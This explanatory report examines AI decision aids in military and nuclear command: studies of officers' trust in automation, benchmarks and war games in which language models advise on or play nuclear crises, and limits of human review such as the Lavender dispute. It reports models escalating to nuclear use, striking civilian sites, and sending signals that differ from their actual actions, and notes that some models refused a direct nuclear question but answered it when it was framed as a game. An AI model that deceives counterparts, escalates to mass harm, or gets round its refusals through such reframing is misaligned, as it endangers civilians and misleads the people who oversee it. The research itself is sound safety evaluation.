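The officers never received any advice, so the survey cannot show whether they would follow it when it was wrong. It also had fewer than 100 usable responses, and Lushenko says the sample does not represent the US military. It does show that senior officers do not automatically trust AI. One wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

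Younger officers may have different standards. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They were more willing than the senior officers to trust less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. These findings and the West Point results suggest that researchers should not assume the military has a single attitude to AI.

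### Why people check an accurate aid less

Good performance can make an aid's remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that describes this pattern. People who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking.

Checking less often can be sensible. If a check always catches an error, it is worth making when:

chance of error × harm from a missed error > cost of checking

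An officer should therefore make fewer checks as an aid improves, unless a missed error would be extremely harmful. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its user checks 80% of its answers. A better aid is wrong in 1% of cases, but its user checks only 10%. Over 1,000 answers:

| | Errors by the aid | Errors the user catches | Errors the user misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate aid | 100 | 80 | 20 |
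| More accurate aid | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The better aid still leaves fewer uncaught errors overall, even though its user misses 90% of its errors and the other aid's user misses only 20%. It becomes the worse choice if each missed error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as one missed with the other aid. This could happen if the better aid fails mainly in crises, after years of routine work have taught its user to check rarely.

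A medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much damage misplaced confidence can do. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

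| | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much this early success contributed to the fall. It does show that experts can accept a machine's wrong suggestions and make errors they would usually avoid. The radiologists could see the image, just as the Australian cadets could see the video, but the two groups behaved very differently. Mammograms are harder to interpret than a video of someone holding a camera, and the radiologists had no warning that the suggestions might be wrong. Both factors probably make people rely more on an aid. Intelligence about a rival's intentions is more like the mammogram, because it is also hard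 to interpret.

### Explanations and training

Explanations can change how much people trust an aid. In the Israeli experiments, more information made participants as willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from a machine as one based on intelligence from a human. That is an improvement if the machine's intelligence is sound. If the same information also persuaded officers to approve bad targets, it would have reduced algorithm aversion but increased misuse.

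A useful explanation gives people something they can check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that, in a task managing uncrewed vehicles, transparency helped people tell when to follow an aid, but displaying the aid's confidence in its advice did not. Some earlier studies found that confidence displays helped, but their participants were also doing a second task and may have relied on the confidence figure because they had less time to check the advice.

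This suggests that telling a command's analysts that an aid is "87% confident" is a poor substitute for showing them its evidence. An analyst who sees only the percentage can't tell that the aid identified a missile launcher from a single blurred photograph, and so doesn't know to ask for another.

Training can also help, especially if trainees see the aid fail. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, reviews research in which people who encountered an aid's errors during training later checked its advice more often. A headquarters could insert realistic errors into exercises and tell staff afterwards which ones they missed. The exercises would also have to include correct but surprising advice, or staff might learn to reject anything unusual.

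The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that researchers had had little success in reducing over-reliance, including with measures meant to encourage checking. Participants in the study missed prescribing errors that the software did not flag and acted on its incorrect alerts. However, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so withdrawing the software to prevent over-reliance would also have lost that benefit.

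### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two air defence accidents in 2003 show the danger of trusting machines too much. Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The crews normally left the automated settings on.

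In the opposite case, the crew of the USS Vincennes acted against their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues give the incident only one sentence and don't say whether the crew saw the correct information and disbelieved it or never took it in. Better calibrated trust would help a crew that disbelieved the information, but one that never took it in would need a clearer display or fewer distractions.

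The Patriot and Vincennes crews were doing similar work, so air-defence training does not seem to make people consistently trust or distrust the machine. A warning to "trust the machine less" might have helped the Patriot crews but would have been the wrong lesson for the Vincennes crew.

Both cases are also unusual because they ended in disaster. Investigators don't write reports on the many occasions when a crew correctly follows or overrides a machine, so the cases cannot show which mistake officers make more often. They do show that both mistakes happen in combat as well as in surveys of students.

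### How much carries over to strategic command

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by pointing out that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. This is a reasonable defence of the sample, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about those officials. None of the experiments observed a head of state, and the stakes in all of them were imaginary.

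The Israeli results suggest that aversion to machine advice grows with the harm a decision could cause. If this pattern extended to nuclear war, a president would be extremely reluctant to act on a machine's advice to strike. But in a nuclear warning the machine's advice might be to wait, and a president who distrusted that advice could be more likely to launch.

Participants in the experiments were also told whether the advice came from a machine. A national leader may not know this because, as Shanahan warns, text from a model can enter an assessment without attribution. After several human advisers have passed the assessment on, the leader may trust it as much as the Israeli participants trusted human intelligence officers.

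Another gap in the evidence is whether people fail to act when an aid gives no warning. The West Point experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test for this failure. The Minab strike may have involved such a failure. In strategic warning, officers could make a similar error by assuming that a rival's forces are at rest because no alert has appeared.

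Participants also worked alone, whereas a command works in teams with ranks and procedures. Colleagues can catch an error or make it harder to challenge. The Army War College game, in which one player defended the machine's flawed plan, resembles staff work more closely than any of the surveys does.

A better experiment would give teams of senior officers and former officials an aid to use for several weeks, long enough to learn from its record. Researchers would then run a simulated crisis in which the aid gives one wrong assessment, gives one correct assessment that contradicts what the team believes, and fails to warn of one real danger. Only some teams would be told which parts of their briefings came from the aid. The researchers would also need teams working without the aid, since people who reject a machine's advice may have good reasons of their own.

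## What do language models advise in a nuclear crisis?

When asked a single question about a crisis, language models rarely advise using nuclear weapons, but they fairly often advise threatening to use them. In long simulated crises, they have nearly always escalated to nuclear use. Some of the same models launch a nuclear strike almost every time if the rules of a game make it the winning move. Nobody can judge most of this advice as right or wrong, so researchers measure which options the models choose and how consistently.

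### Three studies from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a single language model played eight nations interacting over 14 days. Each day, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models in the study escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. The nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons.

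Only one study discussed here compared language models with people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, using a game with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in this study could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

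Shrivastava and colleagues had language models answer crisis questions in their own words. The models' decisions changed when the researchers reworded a question and also when they repeated it unchanged.

These studies used models now several generations old, but later tests have found the same escalation, sensitivity to the scenario and inconsistency.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models went through three steps without seeing the other's choice:

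1. Reflect. The model assesses the situation, its own ability to forecast, and whether the opponent's past actions have matched its words.
2. Forecast. It predicts the opponent's next action and gives its level of confidence.
3. Decide. It chooses a public signal, which states what it intends to do, and a private action, which is what it actually does.

A model's actions can differ from its signals. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, it went beyond its signals in 60% to 70% of cases, and opponents failed to adjust.

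The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw a description of each action but not its number on the scale. The simulation included accidents, which could push a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

Payne reports that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on cities and the enemy's homeland. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its slightly less extreme choices.

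No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down, though Payne's figures vary. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short essay on the tournament, says that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, 25% is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including threats. The paper puts the rate after tactical use or anything higher at 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix, a figure that rests on very few cases.

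### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline:

| | No deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Typical highest action | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | Threatening cities or giving a final nuclear warning |

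Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept signalling and showing restraint while its opponents took territory. When it played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. This was the only one of the 21 games without tactical nuclear use. With a deadline approaching, its reasoning was that it would certainly be defeated unless it used nuclear weapons. Even then, it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

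Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm limit, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If Payne is right, testers who tried only open-ended scenarios would have approved a model that behaves quite differently when time is short, such as after a missile warning.

The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the model read that its government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". In another, it read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Neither story without a deadline pushed the model as strongly towards nuclear weapons. Payne says that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story when the deadline was not enforced, which would support the deadline explanation,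 but the paper's list of open-ended games does not include that story. A cleaner test would run every story with and without a deadline.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which makes the Donovan staff tool used in the Army War College exercises. Their benchmark asks a model for advice on one decision at a time. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest are divided equally among arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build one's own.

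The researchers put different countries into each scenario and added sentences that could affect the decision, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers. The researchers randomized the order of the options each time.

In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: avoid further escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. These are the results for all the escalation scenarios:

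| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five runs agree | Prompts whose runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
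| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Threats accounted for at least 85% of those answers for every model. Random choice would select one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time, so every model chose them less often than chance. Nobody has given the same questions to human experts, so it isn't clear whether the models threaten nuclear force more often than people would.

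The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, it recommended a nuclear option and no escalation at all in different runs. Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression was inconsistency, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it gave non-nuclear advice in other runs.

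Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

### The country, the wording and the language

The models' advice varied greatly with the country they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of escalation answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and France, and 10% for the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States.

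These differences may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the models may also have learned stereotypes from their training text, and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations. If a US staff had a model play North Korea in an exercise, the model would probably threaten nuclear force about three times as often as when advising the staff itself. The officers could then expect North Korea to be more reckless than it is.

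Adding sentences to the escalation scenarios had smaller effects. Some versions of each scenario included statements that the country's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These statements raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other models.

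A model's advice can depend on the language of the analysis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country on the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs.

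Touchent then added a one-sentence instruction to write all of the analysis in a particular language. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to write the analysis in English and in 37% when told to write it in Japanese. The Japanese analysis often brought up moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. Without the instruction, Claude had launched in 40% of runs, so telling it to write in English more than doubled the rate, even though it had presumably been writing in English already.

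The language effect did not appear in every model. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and version, and three other models behaved similarly. Each combination had only 30 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models choose targets that the laws of war protect. In each simulation, six nations, all played by the same model, fought an air conflict for 14 turns. They could strike military sites, civilian sites such as hospitals, and dual-use sites such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, among other options. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

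| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect two of the models' strikes on dual-use sites. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 82% more of these strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA chose 48% more in Eastern Europe. Drinkall gave the nations no real names, so something about the region alone must have changed the choices, though the study doesn't show what.

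Estimated deaths from the average strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These numbers are useful only for comparison, because Drinkall estimated the deaths for each type of target from three historical attacks. They still suggest that a test that stops after a few turns could miss the worst choices.

### Why one study reports 95% and another 8% to 23%

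The two headline figures from 2026 seem to conflict because they count different things. In Payne's study, models played leaders through a whole crisis, and the 95% is the share of games in which either side reached the level of tactical nuclear use at least once. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models advised on a single decision, and the 8% to 23% is a share of their answers, with threats included.

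The number of decisions makes the biggest difference. An average game in the tournament had about 31 of them, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent chance q of reaching the level of nuclear use, the chance that a game would reach it at least once is:

1 − (1 − q)³¹

With q at 10%, the result is 96%, so nearly every game could reach nuclear use even if 90% of the decisions did not. An appendix to Payne's paper supports a value of q in this range. It lists 28 actions involving nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if all the final actions in every game also involved nuclear use, the total would be 70 out of 658 actions, or 11%.

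The benchmark is less reassuring if a model is consulted repeatedly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its answers. By the same formula, 31 independent decisions at that rate would include at least one such recommendation about 45% of the time. This is only an illustration, because decisions in a real crisis affect one another. But the rate per answer is the relevant figure only for a staff that consults a model once. A staff that consults it throughout a crisis should consider the chance of at least one extreme recommendation.

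Drinkall's results show the same effect. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation may have been as little as 1.4% of its choices. Even so, two-thirds of the simulations included at least one civilian strike.

The 95% may also overstate actual nuclear use. Payne's scale ranks threatening to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so a side that made the threat without firing anything counts as having reached nuclear use. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three different games and none went on to actual use, the figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81%. Accidents may account for a few more games, but nuclear use would still be very common.

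### Do the games reward escalation?

Payne's game does reward escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. There was no penalty for the number of people killed. The stories also warned the models that backing down would bring disaster. Gemini's "madman" style may owe something to the instructions as well, since the profile of one of the leaders described an unpredictable man with a taste for dramatic gestures. (Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style.)

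The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, since GPT-5.2 played by the same rules and held back until it lost. They also don't explain why no model made even a symbolic concession. On the scale of actions, such a concession was only 5 points below returning to the starting positions, while a tactical nuclear strike was 450 points above it. A concession would therefore have given up almost no territory. The warnings about looking weak, or something the models learned in training, are more likely causes.

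The best evidence that rules matter comes from three models that took both of the adviser tests:

| Model | Recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' crises | Launched in Touchent's game, in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Under 0.01% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 53% to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.8% | 83% to 100% |

In the prompt for the game, Touchent tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, that launching wins immediately and that the enemy cannot retaliate. The results show that the models will launch when a prompt favors it this strongly, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would advise a strike in a real crisis. Some models refused when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a game.

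That finding still matters to a headquarters because its staff could accidentally recreate Touchent's game by asking a model for the plan most likely to defeat the enemy and leaving out everything else they care about. A ranking by damage expectancy leaves out escalation in much the same way. The rules also did not determine the result for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when it was losing.

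### Do fixed menus distort the answers?

In the benchmark, four of the five choices in a crisis involve a threat or the use of force. A real adviser could also suggest consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for better intelligence, but the benchmark does not include these options.

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of fixed answer choices by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and asking for the model's own proposal. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation (19%) and 14 of 24 on arms control (58%). In all 14 arms control cases, the model proposed cooperation with conditions. The benchmark's arms control figures are therefore doubtful, because a model that seemed to reject an agreement might have recommended one on different terms.

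The crisis results are more robust. Two of the researchers compared the models' 40 alternative proposals across all topics with the original options. At least one researcher matched 28 of the proposals to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Only one of the 40 included anything nuclear. The menu of options may therefore exaggerate nuclear threats somewhat, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

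Choosing from a fixed list of options doesn't seem to be the main reason models answer inconsistently. Shrivastava and colleagues found inconsistency even when models answered in their own words. The order of the options had some effect in the benchmark, but on the crisis questions no model chose any one position more than 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Payne's menu included eight ways to back down, but all were one-sided, such as withdrawing or ceasing military activity. None was a deal in which both sides gave something up at the same time. The tournament therefore shows that the models would not make one-sided concessions, but it did not test whether they would accept a fair bargain.

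### Would newer models do better?

These tests lag behind model releases. Jensen and colleagues collected answers between July and October 2026, but their version of Claude dated from September 2025. None of these studies includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody seems to have published comparable results for them.

Newer models may give different advice, because developers change their safety training from one version to the next and a more capable model may notice when a prompt leaves out something important. But the newest models in the published tests do not all show restraint. When its side was already winning Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while GPT-5.2 launched every time.

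Some tendencies may persist after a model is updated. Payne notes that an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in simpler games found similar styles in older models from the same three companies. Google's were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. These findings are a reason to check a new model for its predecessor's tendencies, but they cannot replace a test of the new model.

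A good score may also become less informative over time, because Jensen and colleagues have released all of their scenarios. This lets other researchers check their work, but it also lets developers train models on the questions. A command that wanted to compare suppliers would need some unpublished scenarios.

### What happens when a staff asks once

A staff officer who asks a model for advice will usually get one confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The benchmark gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs gave the same answer on 43% of prompts, at least four did on 67%, and at least three did on 85% or more. If the most common of the five answers is the model's usual advice, about one answer in five differs from it.

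If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a particular question, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. If two headquarters each ask once, there is a 32% chance that only one will receive it. They might then argue over which had better intelligence, even though their answers differed only by chance.

Asking a few more times helps less than it seems to. By the formula for perfect records used earlier, five non-nuclear answers in a row are compatible with a model that recommends a nuclear option 45% of the time. After 30 such answers, the limit falls to about 10%. A computer can produce 30 answers quickly, so a staff could run the question many times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and report the whole spread. A commander would learn much more from a report that the model recommended restraint in 24 runs and a nuclear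 threat in six than from either answer alone.

The spread shows how stable the advice is, not how likely it is to be right. Thirty answers from one model can also all be wrong for the same reason, such as a false assumption in the prompt. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. A technician could set a model to give nearly the same answer every time, but this would only hide the problem, because the officer would still get different advice by changing a few words in the prompt.

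## Does a human with the final say correct a bad recommendation?

A person with the final say can correct a bad recommendation only if they notice in time that it is bad. Officials often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, as Cotton did in the Senate, meaning that a person must approve the decision. NTI (2025), a US non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports concern among its advisers that human approval may be necessary but not sufficient. Kahn (2025) goes further in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that the phrase creates a false sense of security.

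### From raw reports to the leader's desk

Suppose a rival moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases, and 4,000 reports about it reach a US headquarters overnight. AI aids can shape the president's choice at five points before the president sees anything:

1. Filtering. An aid marks 40 of the reports as relevant. Example: it drops a local news item announcing a military exercise that week.
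2. Summarising. A language model condenses the 40 reports into a page. Example: "probably an exercise, though one source disagrees" becomes "unusual activity, purpose disputed".
3. Choosing the options. An aid drafts three responses. Example: calling the rival's leader is not among them, because the software's catalogue contains only military actions.
4. Ordering the options. The aid ranks the three by score. Example: a strike comes first because the score counts launchers destroyed.
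5. Stating confidence. The aid attaches a percentage. Example: it is 95% sure that the vehicles in a photograph are launchers, but after two rounds of editing the figure sits beside a sentence about a coming attack.

The president could reject the strike, choose the second option and feel fully in charge, without learning about the exercise or considering a phone call.

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, distinguishes this problem from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets. Telling people to be sceptical of the machine helps with automation bias, but it doesn't let them weigh options they were never shown.

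Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, saw the filtering problem in a training exercise. An AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a particular man, who left through a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's footage a low priority. When another sensor suggested he had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. This is one anecdote, but it shows that the analyst needed a second sensor and access to the original footage to catch the error.

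Staff shaped leaders' choices long before AI. On April 25, 1945, President Truman read a memo on the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build it. Groves began by presenting the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives, and further on he wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, argues that the memo framed the bomb's use as a foregone conclusion, although Truman could have prevented it. Truman could at least have asked Groves why Japan had always been the target, but a president reading a summary that several people and a language model have edited may not know whom to ask.

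### The same three options, in a different order

An experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* shows how much the options people are given can affect what they choose. The researchers asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a costly ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. Half chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill about 100,000 civilians, while the other half had the same choice with a strike that would kill about 2 million. The researchers then offered everyone all three options.

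| First choice offered | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either nuclear strike once all three options were available |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Ground war or a strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Some of the rise in the second row needs no psychological explanation, because a person can reject a larger strike and accept a smaller one. But both groups ended with the same three options, and the group that had considered the larger strike first was nearly 8 percentage points more willing to use a nuclear weapon. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the likely cause is that the smaller strike seemed mild compared with the larger one.

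The participants were members of the public answering an online survey, whereas a president would have advisers and much more at stake. Still, an aid that listed the most destructive option first could make the next one look moderate, even if nobody intended it to.

### How many minutes does a president have?

A missile launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out how staff would use the time if the president wanted to launch land-based missiles before Russian warheads arrived:

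| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | Staff alert the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars confirm the attack by about minute 15 |
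| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews check that it is genuine |
| 22 to 27 | The land-based missiles launch |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On Blair's schedule, the president gets seven minutes to deliberate, and as few as two after the radars have confirmed the attack. Other estimates differ because they allow more or less time for the other steps. The Congressional Research Service estimates less than 10 minutes, NTI cites a maximum of 12, and Lewis, an arms control specialist, estimates two or three at best. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave no time, because the other steps on Blair's schedule would take up its whole 15-minute flight, with ten minutes before the president starts to deliberate and five between the decision and the first launch.

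The briefing lasts one minute, or about 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Those words must cover the attack, the possible responses and how many people each response would kill. The president can't check the filtering, the summary or the ranking in that time, and the first recommendation may be the only one discussed at length.

A president does not have to launch before the warheads arrive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the current system point out that US forces can survive a first strike and that no rule requires a launch on warning. Carter administration officials argued, in a critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), that a president could decide in a few minutes but should not have to. Many nuclear crises would also unfold over days or weeks, which would give a leader time to question the advice, although the aids would also have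 had longer to shape it.

AI could also give leaders more time by processing warning data faster, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. If software saved two minutes before the briefing, the president could have nine minutes instead of seven. But someone would have to reserve those minutes for the president, or the staff might use them for a longer briefing or an earlier launch.

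### What a hurried review leaves behind

A simple formula shows why time matters to any reviewer, from a junior analyst to a president:

remaining error rate = aid's error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. In the last row of the table, 30 of those errors come from information that the aid filtered out, so the reviewer cannot find them.

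| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors left | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has time to check and catches 60% | 30 | 20 | 2% |
| Has only seconds and catches 10% | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Has time and catches 60% of visible errors, but most errors are hidden | 12 | 38 | 3.8% |

The hurried reviewer is barely better than no review. The reviewer in the last row has plenty of time but does only a little better. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would miss the 30 hidden errors, or 3%.

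Reviewers also reject good advice. If the hurried reviewer wrongly rejects just 1% of the 950 correct recommendations, the command loses about ten good recommendations while stopping five bad ones. The review would do more harm than good unless approving a bad recommendation is at least twice as harmful as rejecting a good one. With strikes it often is, because an officer can usually reconsider a rejected target the next day but cannot undo a bombing.

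A second reviewer helps if they look for errors independently. If they caught 60% of the 20 errors the careful reviewer missed, eight would remain. But one who reads the same summary and assumes a colleague has checked it may catch none. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre for much the same reason.

### The dispute over Lavender

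The best-known claim about hurried review comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into the Israeli targeting aid of that name. It reported that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects with little human oversight. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, an unnamed source described the human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and spoke of spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence.

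By this account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, its list reached 37,000 people at one point, and the army knew the system was right only about 90% of the time. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but could not verify them. If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was a man would have caught almost none of those mistakes if the people wrongly listed were also men. Spending two minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would not have helped, because the officer needed a different source of information.

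Israel's military, the IDF, disputes this account. In a statement it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Its rules require an analyst to examine each case independently and a second officer to approve the target. After a separate assessment of the likely harm to civilians, a commander decides whether to strike. The NZ Herald also later reported that an analyst vets the recommendations of Israel's targeting software before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin share the doubts about seconds-long review.

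None of these accounts gives a measured review time, so they do not disprove the 20-second figure. A rule requiring an independent examination is also weak evidence that tired officers carried one out in the first weeks of a war. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both sides may be partly right, since the military describes how the process should work and the unnamed officers describe how people used it under pressure.

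Elliott's best evidence is the pace of the bombing. The air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were available at any one time and doubts that they could have reviewed the targets diligently. But at that pace, ten lawyers could give each target about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, which is short but about 50 times as long as 20 seconds. Staff may also have approved some targets before the war. In a reply to the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objects that not every target needs a legal review, so a shortage of lawyers would not prove that the army was careless.

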